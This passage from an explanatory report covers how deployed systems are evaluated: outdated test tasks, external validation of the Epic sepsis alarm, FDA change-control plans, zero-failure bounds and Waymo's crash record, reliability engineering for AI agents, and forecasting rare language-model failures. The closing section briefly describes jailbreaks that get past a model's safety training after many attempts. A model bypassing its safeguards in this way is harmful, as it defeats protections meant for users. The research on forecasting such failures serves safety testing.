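Thomas and colleagues made all these forecasts retrospectively, by running recent models on old tasks and treating each task's date as the current date, so a forecast for 2015 describes a model that did not exist in 2015. The experiment shows how scores vary with the age of the tasks, but not how users of a real product change their requests in response to what it can do.

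### Fresh tasks or comparable scores

Old tasks can also mislead a team choosing between models. On the arXiv dataset, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average of all past scores for each of the 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but a version of Qwen3-32B with thinking mode was the best model in ten of those years. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, which continued to dominate the average. Across all the datasets, using the latest year's score instead of the average roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than two points worse than the best one.

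A more accurate forecast does not always lead to a better choice of model. The latest month's score predicted accuracy better than the long-term average did, but it was slightly worse at picking the best model. When a month's tasks are hard, every model's score falls, as happened on the new ImageNet pictures. Accounting for this shared drop improves every forecast without changing the ranking. When Thomas and colleagues removed the error that all the models shared, most of the latest month's advantage disappeared, leaving only a 3% reduction in error.

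A team that replaces its tasks every year gets a better estimate of current quality but can no longer directly compare scores from different years. Suppose version 1 of an assistant scored 80% on last year's tasks and version 2 scores 78% on this year's. If the team also runs version 1 on this year's tasks and it scores 73%, then version 2 is five points better on current requests, and the tasks have become seven points harder for version 1. Without the extra run, the team could easily conclude that the assistant had become worse and reject an improvement. The ImageNet dispute shows that even a careful attempt to match an old test's difficulty can miss by several points.

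As a compromise, a team can keep a fixed set of tasks for comparing versions and add a fresh set for estimating current quality. Fresh tasks can come from recent requests, much as OpenAI resamples real conversations before a release. The team should record the date of every task, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, so that it can report results by period and notice when results on the old tasks no longer predict results on the new ones. It also needs to run each new set on the old version while that version is still available, because it can't test a model once the provider has withdrawn it.

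## A sepsis alarm tested in another hospital

When a hospital adopts a diagnostic program that its developer tested elsewhere, it has to rely on results from other patients to judge how well the program will work on its own. One well-documented case is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing.

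Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 using vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other data in the patient's record. A score above the hospital's chosen threshold triggers an alarm. The model is a statistical formula with fixed weights, so the same record always gets the same score, but it still did much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

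### The Michigan test

An external validation tests a model on data from an organisation that played no part in building it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports one at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Epic had built the model using more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three other health systems. The Michigan validation used 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

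A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if the patient had a relevant diagnostic code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan group measured 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

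Michigan's alarm threshold was a score of 6. At that threshold:

- The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%.
- It raised no alarm for 83% of the patients without sepsis, which is its specificity.
- It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. This share is the positive predictive value.

Doctors had already treated many of the flagged patients. Only 183 of the 6,971 alarms, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

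Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

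### Timing and the doctors' own suspicions

An alarm is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the result depends on this. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time using each patient's highest score up to a different cut-off:

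| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. Epic's reported range lies between the first two rows, so a difference in timing alone could produce a gap as large as the one at Michigan, though this does not prove that it did.

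The timing matters more because the model's inputs include antibiotics. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score can reflect the doctor's suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage. A test that includes scores from after the prescription gives the model credit for detecting sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded scores after the first sign of treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The extra fall of 0.06 roughly indicates how much Epic's model relied on what doctors were already doing.

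The AUROC of 0.47 probably makes the model look slightly worse than it was. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours. Patients who stay longer are scored more times and so have more chances of a high score, which can push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the scores are uninformative.

### Definitions and patients

Changing the definition of sepsis changes the result even when the scores stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a revised version of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They judged the same scores by three standard definitions:

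| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |
| SEP-1 | Federal quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |

In this comparison, the model's score depends on how sepsis is defined. A hospital that judged the model by SEP-1 would think it better at ranking patients than one that used the CDC's definition, even if both had the same software and patients.

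The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the original model at four health systems, using the same definition of sepsis and method of analysis at each. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Hospitals also differ in how quickly staff order tests and treatment, so not all of the variation comes from the patients.

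Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the original gap. Doing so would require scoring Epic's development patients and Michigan's patients using the same definition and cut-off. Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined results from 922,754 encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of only 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

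### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

An alarm can become less trustworthy when patients change, even if the model is just as good at telling the sick from the healthy. The share of alarms that are right depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

share of alarms that are right = s · v / (s · v + (1 − c) · (1 − v))

Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and v is the prevalence. Take a classifier with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

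| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) |
| Correct alarms | 120 | 30 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Alarms that are right | 60% | 24% |

The classifier is the same at both hospitals. Hospital B has fewer patients with sepsis and more patients without it who can set off a false alarm. This is a pure label shift, so the AUROC would not change, because it does not depend on prevalence.

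Real results are similar. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested Epic's revised model where 3.3% of patients had sepsis. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%, but only 14.5% of alarms were correct.

A hospital that knows its own prevalence can use the formula to correct a published figure, much as a developer reweights test results. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often change. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most patients in intensive care are very ill, so it is harder to identify those developing sepsis.

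### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters, after each of the four health systems had retrained it. To compare the sites, they chose the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%:

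| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and its results were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Local retraining may explain why the results now agreed better with Epic's, but Epic and the outside researchers also now used the same definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. The study cannot separate the two effects because every site retrained the model.

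MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon or Emory because sepsis was rarer there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct. One hospital should not copy another's threshold, because a threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37.

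The 60% figure leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If none of them got a useful alarm, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

The study may also have overestimated the model's performance because doctors were seeing its alarms. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alarm can prompt those orders, which makes it more likely to be counted as correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against a large effect.

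Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by not showing the model's scores to clinicians. Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then recorded its scores for patients in 2024. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers excluded scores recorded after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate test. The new version therefore predicts sepsis before treatment much better than the original did at Michigan, but some of its accuracy still comes from scores recorded after doctors have begun to investigate.

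Both groups recommend careful adaptation to each hospital, and Wong, Currey and colleagues explicitly call for local validation. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points in such a validation, a hospital needs about 370 sepsis cases. If 3% of encounters involve sepsis, it needs about 12,300 encounters, which a small hospital may take many months to collect.

Even an accurate alarm may not help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study, by Cull and colleagues, that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alarm was introduced. But the study compared two periods and identified cases from billing codes, so the odds may have fallen only because staff started to record milder cases.

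### Approving changes in advance

Retraining creates a regulatory problem because a retrained model is no longer exactly the one the regulator reviewed. In the United States, makers of authorised medical devices generally need to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to get certain changes authorised in advance.

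Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes what the plan should contain:

- the modifications that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain a sepsis alarm every year on each hospital's records. Its plan would state which records it will use for training, which later records it will keep for testing, how it defines sepsis, and how early a score must come to count. It would also set acceptance limits, such as a sensitivity of at least 60% and at least 15% of alarms being correct. If a retrained version missed either limit, the hospital would keep the old one. The plan would not cover extending the alarm from adults to children.

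The plan works like a release gate whose limits the manufacturer sets before seeing the results, as in test-first development. It should also specify how many sepsis cases the test will include, because with too few, a version whose true performance is well below the limit could pass by luck.

The alarm can become less accurate even if nobody changes its software, for example when a new cancer ward opens or doctors start ordering blood cultures earlier. A plan for changing the software does not by itself protect against this. The hospital needs to keep measuring the alarm's accuracy to notice a decline.

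The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding. In August 2026 the agency released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with comments open until 19 October. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no requirements but raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. A manufacturer that uses another company's model cannot plan for every change that company might make to it.

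## Driverless cars: how many miles show that failures are rare

A hospital can collect enough sepsis cases to validate an alarm because about 3% of its patient encounters involve sepsis. Road deaths are much rarer. In the United States, about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven, so a company could test driverless cars for years without seeing a death. A record with no failures is still evidence of safety, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is from the number of miles driven.

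### The bound from zero failures

Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. After n successes and no failures, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

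p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 tasks, this upper bound is about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the agent would have to complete about three million tasks without a failure.

This bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound on the true failure rate doubles to 6/n.

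### Why 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this calculation to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without one.

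Any death during the test raises the number of miles required. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one death, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten, so the company would need about 435 million, 580 million or 1.6 billion miles.

Measuring the death rate takes longer still. To estimate it to within 20%, a company would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If its cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that the cars are safe.

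*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, compares this conclusion with two 1993 papers, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Both papers concerned software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft control software. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that software meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of testing one system.

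Littlewood and Strigini also showed how little testers can infer about future failures from a record without any. If a tester starts with no reason to think one failure rate more likely than another, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t/(t + t), or 50%.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises Kalra and Paddock's estimates, along with those of two companies, for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The figure of 275 million miles does not depend on that distribution, but the estimates of the miles needed to show an improvement do. The paper gives RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles, a distance over which about 44 deaths would be expected, enough for the normal distribution to work fairly well.

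For an 80% improvement, however, the same method gives 78 million miles, which cannot be right, because even cars with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that they are safer than human drivers. Over 580 million miles, two deaths or fewer would be enough to show this, and an exact calculation gives cars with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers an 87% chance of that result. Cars that are far safer than people therefore need far fewer miles to show that they are safer than cars that are only slightly safer do.

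### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest body of driverless travel with published mileage. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
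|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row depends on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Chance cannot explain a difference this large, so the main question is whether the human figures are a fair comparison.

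Waymo takes the figures for human drivers from police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out motorways. It then adjusts these figures in several ways.

People do not report every crash to the police, whereas driverless-car companies must report crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA. Waymo therefore raises the human rate of injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates of crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

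Waymo also calculates the human crash rate by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, a form of importance weighting. The human rate can therefore change even if people drive no differently. For injury crashes, it was 3.91 per million miles on Waymo's page for March 2026 and 3.77 three months later. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting does not account for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

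Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

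To compare like with like, Waymo also sorts crashes into 11 types. For injury crashes, the differences are large but uneven:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The smaller improvement in rear-end crashes may be because a driverless car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records would not count such a car either. For example, if a Waymo braked suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, these figures would not include the crash.

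### Outside checks and objections

Waymo's own researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The paper covering about 57 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. These results are close to the latest ones, but they are not an independent check on the method.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, carried out such a check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver over about 50 million miles.

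TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With 64 Waymo crashes, the 68% reduction has an interval of about 60% to 76%, which does not account for errors in judging which crashes people would report. Doubling the Waymo crash count would lower the reduction to about 37%.

Results also varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crashes and different periods, so both can be right.

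Critics also object to the human drivers used for comparison. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that the human average includes distracted people in old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly answers this objection. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those of all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although their drivers could still be drunk or distracted. Waymo describes the study as still under review.

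Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The figures can support a claim about injuries, but they do not measure how often a stopped taxi blocks a street.

### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Waymo acknowledges that it does not yet have enough miles for a separate claim about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, cars as dangerous as human drivers would match that record 5.2% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Waymo's page does not give the number of deaths, so we can't assume there were none.

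The national rate is also a poor baseline because it includes motorways and country roads. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on mapped urban roads. A fair test would use the rate of deaths per mile on the same city streets. If that rate is lower than the national one, Waymo will need more miles.

Waymo added about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. That would probably be enough to draw a conclusion about deaths if its cars' true death rate is 80% below the national rate. Until then, the fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence of fewer deaths, but only if the remaining crashes are not unusually deadly.

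### When old evidence expires

Waymo's 271 million miles combine several generations of software and hardware, so only some of them come from the car it runs today. The company pools the generations because splitting the miles would make each estimate less precise. According to Pan and colleagues, evidence of reliability remains valid only while the users, inputs, tools and conditions in the operating envelope stay materially unchanged.

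A software update changes the system, even if the roads stay the same. To show that a new version has fewer serious-injury crashes than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. At its recent pace, that takes less than four weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take at least 275 million miles, or more than a year, and Waymo would probably change the software again before then.

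A new city changes the inputs. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and reports this as a 100% reduction. By the zero-failure bound, however, the true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22 there. Atlanta's record alone therefore does not show that the cars have fewer serious-injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* counts 15 cities with a Waymo service, plus a recent launch in Las Vegas, so most of them are outside the analysis.

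Motorways are a harder case because Waymo has driven few miles on them and leaves them out of the comparison. Reweighting cannot make up for the missing data, as with the photographs sent to the bank's assistant. Snow is also missing because the five areas get very little of it.

A company does not have to start from nothing after each change, but it has to assume something about how much the old and new systems have in common. One approach is to count each old mile as a fraction of a new one. Take a new version that has driven 10 million miles without a serious-injury crash, and an old record of three such crashes in 271 million miles. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every crash rate equally likely gives these upper limits for the new version, with 95% probability:

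| Weight given to the old record | Upper limit, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| One tenth | 0.10 |
| Full | 0.03 |

The human rate is 0.21, so whether the new version appears safer than people depends on how much weight the old version's record gets. Full weight is reasonable after a change to the seat heating. After the program that recognises pedestrians is retrained, even one tenth of that weight may be too much, and ten million miles without a serious crash are too few to show whether the new version is safer than people.

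Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change and retesting the affected parts, which assumes that engineers know which parts those are. In a conventional program, engineers can often find them by tracing the code, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour on any input, much as model updates flipped individual answers in the toxicity study.

Waymo instead relies on confidence in its release process. Before each release, it tests the new configuration against acceptance criteria, and it keeps a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough. It later checks this process against the crash record. This confidence, rather than the miles themselves, carries over to a new version or city. The argument gets stronger as the process correctly approves more releases and cities, but a motorway or a snowy city could still present a hazard that the acceptance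 criteria do not cover.

### Simulated crashes

Companies cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release, so they also test cars in simulation and in staged encounters on closed tracks. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times and vary the speed, the light or the position of a pedestrian.

In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software does not make some of the mistakes that kill people.

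Testing the car on reconstructed crashes does not give a death rate, because the test includes only crashes that human drivers had. A driverless car might also cause new kinds of crashes, for example by misreading an unusual road sign. Suppose there would be 11 deaths in a billion miles with human drivers, and the car prevents ten of them but causes five new ones. The total is then six, but the test would miss the five new deaths.

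Simulation brings a second distribution shift, since the simulated sensors and road users may differ from real ones. For example, if the other drivers in the simulation always braked in time, the car would look safer than it is. Engineers can check the simulator by recreating situations that real cars have met and comparing the outcomes, but they will have little real data on the rarest situations, which are the main reason to use simulation.

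### From cars to other AI systems

Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can apply established reliability engineering methods to AI systems generally. They begin with what counts as a failure, the operating envelope and the evidence. For an airline's customer-service agent, a failure might be a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The envelope might be passengers writing in English, under the current refund policy, with a fixed set of booking tools. The evidence would be test results and logs from actual use, including the number of successful requests.

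The next step is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list each way the system could fail, with its causes, warning signs and controls. For example, the airline's agent might cancel the wrong booking because an instruction was ambiguous and its permissions were too broad. The warning sign could be an attempt to open another customer's record, and the control could be a separate program that blocks the action until a person confirms it.

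Accelerated tests produce failures faster than normal use would. An electronics manufacturer might run parts at high temperatures. Engineers who know how heat shortens a part's life can then convert the results into a failure rate at room temperature. For AI systems, Pan and colleagues distinguish between running more tasks, corrupting the inputs and making the environment harsher, for example with bad weather or broken tools. Nobody has a comparable way to convert results from tests with misleading documents or broken tools, so these tests are better at showing how a system fails and recovers than at estimating how often it will fail.

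After release, the same system can fail many times. A recurrent-event model describes how often it fails per unit of exposure, such as miles driven, and whether that rate changes. Engineers collect the failures through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), repair the causes and check whether the rate falls. If it does, they call this reliability growth.

For an AI agent, exposure may be measured in hours of work or tool calls instead of miles, and the choice of unit can change the result. If a new version makes 20 tool calls per task where the old one made 10, and both fail on 2% of tasks, the new version has half as many failures per call, but customers are no better off. Calls also differ in risk, since an agent can do more harm by issuing a refund than by looking up a flight.

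Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a new policy or tighter permissions as repairs, each with a version number and a comparison of the failure rate before and after. Unlike replacing a worn brake, which leaves the steering as it was, retraining a model to fix one fault may create others, so engineers have to look for new kinds of failure as well as check that the old kind has become less frequent.

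### Disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues demonstrate the method on 479 disengagements from California road tests between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, for example when the safety driver takes over. For each company, they modelled the expected number in a month as

miles driven × exp(α + β · month)

Here α sets the starting rate, and β is the monthly trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

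| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | β, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −0.021 ± 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −0.072 ± 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −0.146 ± 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | +0.008 ± 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove much further than the others. Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, while the trends for Waymo and Zoox could be due to chance.

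The Poisson distribution, the simplest model of random events, would have made Waymo's improvement look more convincing. It assumes that the variance of a monthly count equals its average, but the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice the average. Disengagements may have clustered in months with difficult routes or new cars. Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance by multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. An agent's failures are likely to cluster too, for example when a booking system goes down for an afternoon.

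Disengagements are also a doubtful measure of danger. A cautious safety driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a car may do something hazardous without anyone intervening. A company could also lower its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against adding disengagements and collisions together, and they use the trends to judge whether testing is producing improvements, not to measure safety.

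They could not repeat the analysis for AI agents because they found no public record that links agents' failures in use to the amount of work done. Registries of AI incidents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks succeeded, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Driverless cars have a similar gap, because American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

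## Forecasting rare language-model failures from small tests

At its recent pace, Waymo needs about five years to drive a billion miles, while a popular chatbot gets more than a billion requests in a day. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen about 250 times a day, but a test of 10,000 messages would have only a 0.1% chance of including such a failure.

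A test with no failures offers little reassurance at this scale. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 750,000 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is widely used.

### More runs or more prompts?

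Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 runs on average. In system A, every prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run. In system B, one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. The table shows the chance that a test finds at least one failure:

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, one run each | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 prompts, 100 runs each | 99.995% | 9.5% |
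| 100,000 prompts, one run each | 99.995% | 99.995% |

Repeating the 1,000 prompts almost guarantees finding a failure in system A, but it doesn't help with system B, because repetition can't add a bad prompt to a test that lacks one. Using the same 100,000 runs on new prompts can reveal failures in both systems.

New prompts are usually better than repeated ones for estimating an average too, as with the customer-service agents. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), asking each exam question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions and then on more wordings.

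Running a prompt repeatedly can show how likely it is to cause a failure. A prompt that fails in 2% of runs will probably pass a single run, but its failures suggest that slightly different prompts may fail more often.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used such warnings to forecast failures that a test had not yet found. Most of the group work at Anthropic. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) that fails thousands of times in a test but works after a million attempts in use.

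The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that a run on that prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. A higher score means a riskier prompt.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = a·ψ + b, where S is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
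4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n would exceed, −(log n + b)/a, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that this holds for elicitation scores, then check the forecasts against data.

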